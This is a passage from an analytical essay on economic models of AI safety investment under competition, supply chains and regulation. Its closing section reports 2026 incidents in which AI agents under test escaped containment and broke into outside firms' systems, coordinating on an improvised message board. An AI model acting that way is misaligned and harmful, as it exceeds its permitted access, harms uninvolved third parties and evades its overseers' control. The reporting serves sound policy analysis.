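In all of these models, two competitors produce a worse outcome than one, but the models differ on the effect of adding a third or more. That difference matters for AI, which already has several leading developers. A monopoly might still not be safe enough, because a monopolist may ignore harm to the public even with no rival to fear.

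### How much of the haste comes from rivalry?

In most of these models, developers hurry because they want to win the prize (the rivalry term r) and because they ignore part of the risk to others (the spillover). Gan (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In Gan's model, each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to spend on research that makes AI more capable. The danger rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Slower labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spend longer exposed to the risks at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

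In the baseline case, racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Requiring racing labs to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5% would cut the chance only to about 54%. Delay lowers the risk far more than extra safety research here, partly because half of the safety learning in the baseline comes from the passage of time alone.

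Gan compares how much a month's delay would lower the risk with how much it would have to lower the risk for a lab to wait. At racing speed, one more month would lower the cumulative hazard (a running total of the risk) by 0.083. A lab discounts future income by 0.25% a month and counts only a third of the hazard, so if nothing else mattered, it would slow down whenever a month's delay lowered the hazard by more than 0.0075. The contest for the prize must account for the rest of the 0.083, or about nine-tenths of it.

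Removing the contest from the model first closes over 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. Removing the ignored risk first leaves less of the gap for the contest to explain, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard also overrates the prize relative to the danger. The contest explains 65% of the gap on average across the two orders of removal, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25% instead of 75%.

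These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Gan chose how strongly labs respond to the prize so that they would spend half their compute on research, rather than observing their response. Anything else that might make labs hurry, such as optimism about the danger or pressure from investors, is therefore counted as an effect of the contest. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario, and Gan presents them as illustrative. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of response to the prize fits the assumed behaviour.

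In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two rival firms would slow down without a government requiring it. In their model, each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance. A safety threshold, representing alignment research or institutional readiness, advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits.

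Fudenberg and Koh compare two kinds of behaviour, racing and lasting restraint. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either can be, and when the risk is high, only restraint is. Restraint can last because each firm can see the other's progress and respond to it. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

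This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information about rivals is dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level only once. Learning that a rival is close can then only increase the temptation to cut corners, since no team can respond to another's choice. Companies that watch one another for years seem more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though a final race to a decisive breakthrough might be more like a single choice.

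A risk that counts as low in this model can still be alarming. Suppose that joint progress at full speed raises both firms' profits by 4% a year, and that the safety threshold moves half as fast. Slowing to the threshold's pace then lowers their profit growth by 2 percentage points. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of the threshold, the formulas imply that racing is more profitable for the pair than restraint if that risk is below 2% a year. At 1.5% a year, the chance of a disaster within 20 years is 26%. Even firms that coordinated perfectly would race, because the model counts only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms took some of the social losses into account.

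### Releasing too early and too late

Competition can also affect when a developer releases a finished product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses two firms that can launch an AI product now or test it privately and launch later. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. Private tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later.

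For example, suppose that a product has a 30% chance of being unsafe. The whole market is worth 1 per period to a firm with a safe product, and an unsafe product costs its maker 3 in liability if it serves the whole market. When both firms launch together, each gets half of the revenue or the liability. Launching without testing then loses 0.2 on average in the first period for the whole market (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3). Under Choi and colleagues' rules, if both periods count equally, a firm can expect these payoffs:

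| Case | Both wait | It launches alone | Both launch | Only its rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests, separate faults, first mover keeps 80% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Perfect tests, identical faults, first mover keeps 80% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Tests catch 85%, identical faults, first mover keeps 55% | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

In the first case, whether one firm's product is unsafe has no bearing on whether the other's is. A firm does best to match its rival, whether the rival waits or launches. When both firms launch, Choi and colleagues attribute it to fear of missing out.

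In the second case, the products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Each firm then does best by launching early, whatever the other does, and each gets 0.25 instead of the 0.35 it would get if both waited. Similarity makes launching early more attractive because being first matters only if both products are safe, and the probability of that rises from 0.49 in the first case to 0.7 in the second. If only one product is safe, its developer gets the whole market regardless of who launched first. Developers whose systems share data, methods or base models may therefore have more reason to rush, as well as being exposed to the same faults.

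Similarity also lets a firm learn from its rival's launch, and in the third case this reverses the problem. Tests are no longer perfect, so a rival's launch gives better information than private testing, and being first is worth little. Each firm waits for the other to take the risk, although both would earn more if both launched. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. Delay counts as safety investment, so these firms invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit.

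In the general model, as the probability that a product is unsafe rises, firms go from launching too early to launching too late, and then to waiting, which is best for them both individually and jointly. A stronger first-mover advantage and greater similarity make premature launches more likely, while better tests can make them more or less likely.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm. Learning through a launch would be a much worse idea for a system that had escaped its developer's control, or a model whose weights anyone could download. The firms choose only when to launch, and can't make a product safer by spending more on it. The welfare analysis includes harm to the public, but the comparisons in the table count only the firms' profits and liability.

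### People in a laboratory race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. The analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both companies chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. The choices also earned them the following amounts:

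| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine rounds. The company in front won a prize of 100, or each got 50 if they tied. The winner, or each company in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned, while the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a company that had chosen unsafe in every round, and half that for one that had done so in half the rounds.

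If each company must be either always safe or always unsafe, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk, m, is between about 0.515 and 0.921. Over nine rounds, two safe companies earn 9 + 50 = 59 each. A company that switches to unsafe development against a safe rival expects (21.6 + 100)(1 − m), which is more than 59 if m is below 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, unsafe development yields (18 + 50)(1 − m) and safe development yields 5.4, so safe development is better only if m is above 0.921. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be unsafe when m is below 0.515, and for both to be safe when it is above 0.921.

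The groups with a 60% and a 90% maximum risk both fall in the middle range. But people can also react to each other, which changes the prediction at 90%. At that risk, two companies that are always unsafe expect only 6.8 each. A company that starts safe and then copies its rival's last choice loses by half a step, but avoids the setback and keeps 16.6. Fernández Domingos and Han found that when such copying strategies are available, starting safe and then copying is the only equilibrium strategy at 90%.

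The groups facing maximum risks of 60% and 90% didn't behave very differently. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this comparison of unsafe choices in advance, and they found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. Unsafe choices were common even at a maximum risk of 90%.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a participant's next choice. In the fullest statistical model, for a participant who had just chosen safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

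The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, the effect in the title, is weaker. When both companies had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance without a control for first-round choices (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, a lead raised the estimated odds of an unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han didn't plan these analyses in advance and warn against reading them as causal.

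Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that having one made people act less safely. It also leaves out the spillover, because a setback harmed only the company that suffered it. It mainly suggests that people tend to match a rival's risk-taking. Company boards, with more time, money and advice, may behave differently, and so may AI systems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing a version of the same game adopted more extreme policies than people did.

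### When customers and courts reward safety

The case for competition is that customers prefer products that work, a bad accident drives them away, and courts make careless companies pay. All three effects lower r. Tsoy finds that competing firms generally do more safety work than would maximise industry profit, which corresponds to an r below −1/3 in the ring.

Reputation encourages safety work only to the extent that customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Suppose that a unit of safety work costs a developer 0.2 in sales because of delay, but would win 0.6 from its rivals if every customer noticed. If a third of customers notice, the two effects cancel and r is 0. If half notice, r is −0.1 and investment in the ring rises to 1.38. Investment would reach the optimum only if almost 90% noticed. Customers can judge a chatbot's everyday mistakes fairly well, but have little way to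 judge how well its maker guards against rare disasters.

Liability doesn't depend on what customers notice before an accident. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues derive the level of liability that would make it launch when society would want it to:

L = D/(1 + C)

Here D is the total harm from an unsafe product, L is the part the firm pays, and C is the benefit to consumers per unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, C is 1 and the firm should pay for half the harm. Paying for all of it would make the firm too cautious, because it would bear all the harm from failure but receive only half the benefit of success. With two firms, this level of liability aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still launch early to get ahead of the other.

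The firms that raced for AGI at negative expected value showed that the threat of a catastrophe that ruins everyone is a weak deterrent. *The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that such a race can be halted only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But no court can collect more than a company and its insurers have, so liability is probably better suited to harms that a company could pay for and survive.

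Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make a more ambitious case for competition. They show that a user can do nearly as well with several AI models that each serve their maker's interests as with one that serves the user perfectly. This holds if the user's utility function lies near the convex hull of the providers' utility functions, meaning that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own.

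In their example, a doctor consults models from several drug companies. Each model's goals include the patient's health but also favour its own company's drugs. Every drug has exactly one maker, so if all the makers take part, the biases cancel when the models' goals are averaged, leaving only the patient's health.

They prove three results about the equilibria among providers:

- If a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best, the user does essentially as well in every equilibrium by consulting all the models.
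- If the user honestly reports what she expects from each action and tends to choose better ones, without always picking the best, she does nearly as well. A perfectly aligned model must be able to teach her roughly what every action is worth.
- If the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without any such assumption about what a model could teach her.

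To see why the third result holds, suppose the chosen model serves the user much worse than a perfectly aligned one would. The user's goal is close to a weighted combination of the providers' goals, so at least one provider would also prefer the outcome of perfect alignment. That provider could offer an aligned model and win the user, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. If the combination differs from the user's goal by at most ε, the user's loss can't exceed 2ε.

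Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is plausible. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, reworded its instructions 100 times to produce slightly different raters, and found that a weighted combination of these came substantially closer to the original than any single one. Film ratings and opinion surveys gave similar results. These findings make the condition more believable when models err in different directions, but it fails for biases that all providers share. If every company wants people to spend more time with its product, every weighted average of their goals includes that aim too.

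The guarantee covers only how well an AI model serves its user, so it doesn't protect third parties. If the user wants help with a cyberattack, the perfectly aligned AI model in this sense is the one that helps most, and competition pushes providers towards it. Providers in the theoretical model also don't pay for safety work or race to release first. Competition could therefore make r negative for preventing errors that hurt customers and positive for preventing misuse that hurts others. A developer might then do plenty of work to prevent errors and far too little to prevent misuse.

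## What happens when one company builds on another's model?

In the one-way network, a provider with four dependent customers fell 31% short of the optimum because it gained nothing from making their products safer. But companies that build on a model usually pay for it, and the provider may earn more if the finished product is safer. The provider also does its safety work first, so it can take into account how its customers will respond. Two theoretical models add payments and timing to the chain, and their results differ on whether a weak safety rule can make the final product less safe.

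### A provider and an app maker

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a provider that makes a general-purpose model and an app maker that adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality customers pay for, and events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, if there are any.
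2. The companies agree on the provider's share of revenue, σ. The app maker gets the rest.
3. The provider does x_P units of safety work.
4. The app maker sees this and adds x_A units, so the final product's safety level is x_P + x_A.
5. The product earns r for each unit of safety, and the companies divide the revenue.

If either company abandons the product, both get nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are

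provider: σr(x_P + x_A) − c_P x_P²

app maker: (1 − σ)r(x_P + x_A) − c_A x_A²

Here c_P and c_A measure how expensive safety work is for the provider and the app maker. The app maker pays only for the safety work it adds to the provider's.

The app maker moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Without rules, it adds safety work until the marginal cost, 2c_A x_A, equals its share of the extra revenue, (1 − σ)r. It therefore adds (1 − σ)r/2c_A, regardless of how much the provider has done. The provider foresees this and does σr/2c_P of safety work.

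If r and both costs equal 1, the final safety level is 0.5 however the companies split the revenue. If they split it equally, each does 0.25 units of safety work and gets a payoff of 0.1875. Their combined payoff would be highest if each did 0.5 units, for a payoff of 0.25 each. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3.

Each company invests too little in safety because it receives only half of the revenue from its safety work, and the other company receives the rest. This shortfall arises even though neither company's safety work makes the other's more valuable. A different split wouldn't solve the problem, because each company would need all of the revenue to choose the optimal amount, and raising one share lowers the other.

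### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose a regulator requires the app maker to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product would have reached 0.5 anyway, but the provider can now do no safety work and leave the app maker to reach 0.49 alone. That costs the app maker 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so the app maker is just willing to do it. The provider then gets 0.245, compared with 0.1875 before.

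Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49 because the provider cuts 0.25 units and the app maker adds only 0.24 more. The provider cuts its work because, under the floor, the app maker's work substitutes for it unit for unit. Without the floor, the app maker would still have contributed only 0.25 units, so the provider would have had no reason to cut.

With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Lower floors in that range reduce safety more, by almost a quarter when the floor is just above 0.375. Below 0.375, the provider keeps working because it would lose too much revenue by stopping. If the provider's share of revenue is only 10%, the harmful range shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.5, because the provider was doing little safety work to begin with.

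In Laufer and colleagues' example of the 0.49 floor, the companies can renegotiate their revenue split once they know the rule, and they choose the split with the highest combined payoff. The provider then receives about 88% of the revenue and does 0.245 units of safety work. The app maker adds another 0.245 and breaks even. Their combined payoff is 0.370, close to the 0.375 they had without the rule and well above the 0.250 they would get with an equal split. Renegotiation therefore recovers most of the lost profit, but final safety stays at 0.49, so it doesn't recover any of the lost safety.

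Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these quadratic costs, some weak floor on the app maker will backfire at every split that gives both companies a share. In a revised version of the paper, they extend the result to products with both performance and safety, where it holds whenever both companies would invest in both qualities without any rules. They also simulate 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits, and find cases of backfiring whether the companies bargain to maximise the sum of their payoffs, the product or the smaller of the two.

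The condition about voluntary investment matters because a rule can reduce safety work only if companies already do some. Suppose customers pay 1 for each unit of performance and 0.2 for each unit of safety, and p units of performance and s units of safety cost p² + s² + 2zps. A positive z means that each makes the other more expensive. The companies will invest in both only if z is below 0.2. If customers paid as much for safety as for performance, the limit would be 1. A rule is therefore more likely to backfire for kinds of safety that customers value, such as accurate answers, than for kinds they hardly notice.

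In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a food-safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. The model identifies a way that a rule could fail, but not how often real rules do, and Laufer says it does not measure any existing law.

### Floors for both companies

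The table applies the model's formulas to several rules, with an equal split of revenue throughout.

| Floor for provider | Floor for final product | Provider's work | App maker's work | Final safety | Provider's payoff | App maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
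| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strong floor for the app maker alone raises safety. The provider has to do 0.29 units to keep the app maker from abandoning the product, but it does no more than that and takes all the profit. Only the last rule leaves both companies better off than they would be without regulation, and in this example it matches their joint optimum exactly.

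Laufer and colleagues show that the same kind of improvement is always available in the quadratic model when both companies share revenue. Suppose a rule makes each company do slightly more work than it would choose to. Its own extra work costs almost the same as it earns, because the company would have stopped at the point where a little more work earned only what it cost. But it also gets a share of the revenue from the other company's extra work, so both are better off. As with developers A and B, the companies wouldn't keep a promise to do this without the rule, which acts as a commitment device.

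Setting safety floors for both companies isn't enough if the provider's is too low. When the final product must reach 0.49, the provider will still cut back on safety unless its own floor is at least about 0.24, nearly the 0.25 it would have chosen voluntarily. A floor can also be too high. In this example, the companies would abandon the product if its final safety level had to be above 2.

A private contract might achieve the same result as the two floors. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed revenue share is not the best contract for these companies. If a regulator can measure the provider's safety work, the app maker may be able to measure it too, and could tie payment to it. The case for regulation is stronger when only the regulator can inspect the work, or when outsiders bear some of the harm. The provider may resist floors for both companies, since it earns 0.25 under them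 and 0.41 under the strong floor for the app maker alone.

### Several companies that compete for customers

Tsoy studies one provider whose model serves several competing firms, such as the travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first chooses how much data to use for safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add. Finally, the firms engage in Cournot competition, meaning that they choose how much to sell and prices adjust until customers buy everything on offer.

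If the provider trains on n units of data and a firm adds k units of its own, the firm's effective amount of safety data is

N = k + n^τ

where τ is between 0 and 1, because general data is less useful for a particular firm's task. With τ = ½, 100 units from the provider are worth 10 units of the firm's own data. The firm's cost per sale is

a + b/N^β

The first part, a, remains no matter how much safety training there is. The second part is the cost of avoidable accidents. It falls as N grows, but each additional unit reduces it by less than the one before.

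Lower accident costs let a firm sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. Suppose that four firms each sell 100 million units, and one of them does enough safety training to lower its cost by one cent per unit. Tsoy's formulas give these changes in millions of dollars, before subtracting the cost of the training:

| Similarity of products (γ) | Firm's gain | Rivals' loss | Gain in industry profit | Consumers' gain | Gain in market welfare |
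|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.23 |

A γ of 0 means the products don't compete at all, and a γ close to 1 means customers regard them as nearly interchangeable. At 0.8, two-thirds of the firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. The firm counts the whole $1.36 million when it decides how much training to do, although the industry gains only $0.45 million. This is why competing firms do more safety training than would maximise industry profit, using about 73% more effective data if β = 1.

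The result is different under market welfare, which adds consumers' gains to industry profit. By this standard, the firms use about 5% too much effective data at γ = 0.8 but about 6% too little at γ = 0.5. With four firms, use shifts from too little to too much at a γ of about 0.67. Competition can also make firms train less overall. In this model, each firm sells less when there are more competitors, so it gains less from reducing its cost per sale.

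In an appendix, Tsoy also counts the harm that accidents do to consumers, which neither benchmark includes directly. Suppose that whenever safety training saves a firm one cent in accident costs, it also spares consumers half a cent of harm. The social gain in the last row rises from $1.23 million to $1.73 million, and the firms go from using 5% too much effective data to using 11% too little. Counting this harm can also lower the optimal amount of training, because a safer product sells more and training can't prevent all the harm from each sale.

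### What access fees pay the provider for

The provider's incentive to do safety work comes from the fees that other firms pay to build on its model. A safer model saves those firms money, so they will pay more for access to it. But the provider has already paid to train the model by the time they negotiate, and a firm with some bargaining power will keep part of the saving.

For example, suppose four firms each want 30 effective units of safety data. Their own data costs them 10 per unit, while the provider's costs 1 per unit but is worth less to them, with τ = ½. If the provider uses 400 units, each firm gets the equivalent of 20 units and adds 10 of its own. The provider and the four firms then spend a total of about 800 on data, which is the minimum possible. But if the provider has to let each firm keep half of what it saves, the provider does best by using only 100 units. Each firm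 then adds 20 units, and total spending is about 900.

Tsoy concludes that providers invest more in safety when they charge subscriptions than when they charge per token (a small piece of text that a model processes). A subscription costs a firm exactly what the provider receives. A per-token fee costs the firm more than that, because it raises the cost of every sale and the firm loses customers to its rivals. In the earlier case with γ = 0.8, each dollar that the provider collects through per-token fees costs the firm about $1.36. With equal bargaining power, the provider then gets only 37% of the saving, and its best choice falls to about 54 units.

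The final products are equally safe in all of these cases, though, because each firm wants 30 effective units and makes up whatever the provider leaves out. The provider's underinvestment wastes money, since the firms pay more for the same work than the provider would have, but it doesn't cause more accidents.

That changes when the provider does so much training that the firms do none, so final safety depends on the provider alone. In the case with γ = 0.8 and equal bargaining power, if the provider's training lowers every firm's cost by one cent per unit, it collects $0.68 million per firm through subscriptions or $0.50 million through token fees. Both amounts exceed the $0.45 million per firm that the industry gains, because each firm is paying partly to keep up with its rivals, but they are well below the $1.23 million gain in market welfare. The provider therefore invests more than would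 maximise industry profit, but less than would maximise market welfare.

Tsoy finds that transferring part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider changes neither safety investment nor anyone's profit, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost.

### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement for the downstream firms never reduces safety, and one above the level they would choose themselves may lead the provider to do more for safety too. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to the latter's quadratic costs and lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Competition probably matters less than costs and bargaining, because a single firm with Tsoy's costs would respond to the provider in the same way.

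| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each extra unit of downstream safety work | Rises | Stays the same |
| Benefit of each extra unit of final safety | Stays the same | Falls |
| Downstream response if the provider does less | None, without a floor | Makes up the difference, up to the level it wants |
| Provider's income | Revenue share agreed before its safety work | Fee negotiated after its safety work |
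| Effect of a weak downstream floor | Can reduce safety | None |
| Effect of a floor for the provider alone | Raises final safety | May only replace downstream work |

The costs and benefits determine whether a floor gives the provider a new opportunity to leave safety work to the app maker. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the app maker adds a fixed amount of safety work, so it won't make up for the provider's cuts until a rule forces it to. The firms in Tsoy's model aim for a fixed final level of safety, so they already make up for such cuts. If they want 30 effective units, a floor of 29 changes nothing, whatever the provider does.

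The timing of the bargain also matters. Even with Laufer and colleagues' costs, negotiating after the provider has done its work can keep a floor from backfiring. Suppose the companies then agree on a lump-sum fee that divides equally the revenue left after the app maker's costs. Without a floor, the provider does 0.25 units of work, the app maker adds 0.5, and the provider's payoff is 0.1875. Now suppose the final product must reach 0.7. If the provider did nothing, the app maker would spend 0.49 to earn 0.7, leaving 0.21 to divide. The provider would get only 0.105, so it still does its 0.25 units. With this timing, leaving the work to the app maker would reduce the provider's fee by raising the app maker's costs.

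Tsoy's costs alone wouldn't always prevent a safety floor from backfiring. If the provider received a fixed share of revenue and did all of the safety training, a floor set just below the current level of safety could still backfire. The provider could stop training for safety, and the firms would have to do it as long as their products remained profitable. The risk is therefore greatest when a provider's income doesn't fall as its customers' safety costs rise.

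Both models also assume that downstream work can replace the provider's work, even if less efficiently. This is doubtful for faults that only the provider can find or repair. A firm that could not meet a safety floor without the provider's help would have to abandon the provider's model, and the threat of losing customers could make the provider do more. Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model to improve its performance can damage its existing safeguards. A downstream company may then have to do safety work just to keep the level of safety it started with.

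Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, so Tsoy can assume that accident costs grow in proportion to use, fall predictably with more training data and are small compared with the value of the product. The model also relies on firms bearing enough of those costs to pay for a safer model. They would pay much less to prevent a disaster that mainly harmed other people, so access fees would give the provider little reason to prevent it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, neither company would work to reduce such a risk if customers paid nothing for that work and it didn't make performance cheaper to improve. A weak safety floor therefore couldn't backfire by reducing that work.

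## Can the gap be observed among real AI developers?

Nobody seems to have measured the investment gap for real AI developers. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Since then, a few figures on staff and computing power have appeared, and the events of 2026 have shown a good deal about how developers affect one another. But most of the newer research is theory, simulations and laboratory experiments. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a conceptual argument, without spending data, that developers underinvest in preparing for AI failures because they would bear the costs while many others shared the benefits.

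Testing for the gap would require measuring each developer's safety investment, the links between their systems, the strength of complementarity (δ) and the harm to outsiders. Investment figures alone are not enough. Suppose two developers, linked with strength 1, each do 1.25 units of safety work. If each would do 1.25 units whatever the other did, δ is 0 and the standard game has no gap. If δ is 0.2, each would do only 1 unit if the other did nothing, and the optimum is 1.67 units. The same investment is therefore consistent with either no gap or a 25% shortfall. Harm to the public would raise the optimum in either case.

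### Staff, computing power and money

The broadest estimate of safety staff comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. The count includes temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards, but probably misses some permanent staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low, but none would give its own figure.

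In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Anthropic describes both figures as conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

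The closest figure for OpenAI comes from *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), which reported in August that the company's new safety monitoring requires roughly 20% extra compute. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%. The extra compute is 17% of the total compute used for the work OpenAI monitors, but it could be a much smaller share of all the company's compute if OpenAI monitors only part of its work.

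Even less is known about how much money developers spend on safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus for its stock market listing did not disclose its spending on safety research. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute. Multiplying the compute bill by 6% gives about $440 million. This estimate is very rough, because part of the compute served customers, the 6% comes from a single week in the following year, and the figure excludes salaries.

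These figures exclude the cost of delay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If we assume a new model would raise revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost nearly $800 million in sales. On that assumption, a short delay could cost more than a year of safety compute.

Even exact figures for safety's share of spending would not show whether developers underinvest. A developer underinvests if the next dollar it spent on safety would avert more than a dollar of harm, which could be true at 30% of its budget and false at 3%. Safety's share also changes for reasons unrelated to caution. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing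 reveals about its soaring revenues*. If its spending on safety compute had doubled over the same period, safety's share of those expenses would have fallen by nearly half.

The errors in the data are also as large as the gap the theory predicts. If the best share of staff on safety were 4.5%, a 25% shortfall, as in the five-developer ring, would reduce it to 3.4%, which is Glass.ai's estimate. But if Glass.ai missed a quarter of the safety staff, the true share is 4.5%, and there is no shortfall.

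### Grades for safety practice

Independent assessments look at what developers do instead of what they spend. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine companies in July 2026. These are some of the grades in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026):

| | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
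| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |

Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded the previous winter, four did worse, one did better and three stayed the same.

The three leading companies score better on current harms, many of which their own customers notice, than on catastrophes that would fall mostly on outsiders. One would expect this pattern if reputation and liability drive safety work. But a grade measures the distance from the reviewers' standard, and the standard for existential safety may be harder to meet because nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a very capable system. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use. A company can also raise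 its grade by publishing more. And a low grade doesn't establish that a higher one would be worth its cost, which a claim of underinvestment requires.

### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate the attack in August. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) is based on METR's findings. About 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board. Of these, 684 joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test would score their answers, but it didn't improve their scores.

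KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents disclosed by other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. A Meta model entered another company's systems during a test by Irregular, a security contractor. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Irregular had run that test too.

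These incidents are good evidence of dependence, because one developer's lapse harmed companies that had no part in the tests. Where two developers use the same contractor, better precautions by the contractor could protect both of them and anyone their models might attack. The contractor is then like the provider with several dependent customers, and may gain too little from its precautions to take enough of them.

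The incidents also conflict with the standard game's assumption that more safety investment always helps the neighbours. Every break-in happened during an evaluation, which is itself safety work, and testing without enough containment harmed the neighbours. Useful data would have to separate what a developer spends on testing its AI models from what it spends on containing the tests.

None of this shows how large the links are. Anthropic's is the only disclosure on KTVU's list that includes a number of test runs, so it is the only one that allows even a crude rate to be calculated. Google disclosed its break-ins about four months later, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, so the number of known incidents depends partly on outside inquiries.

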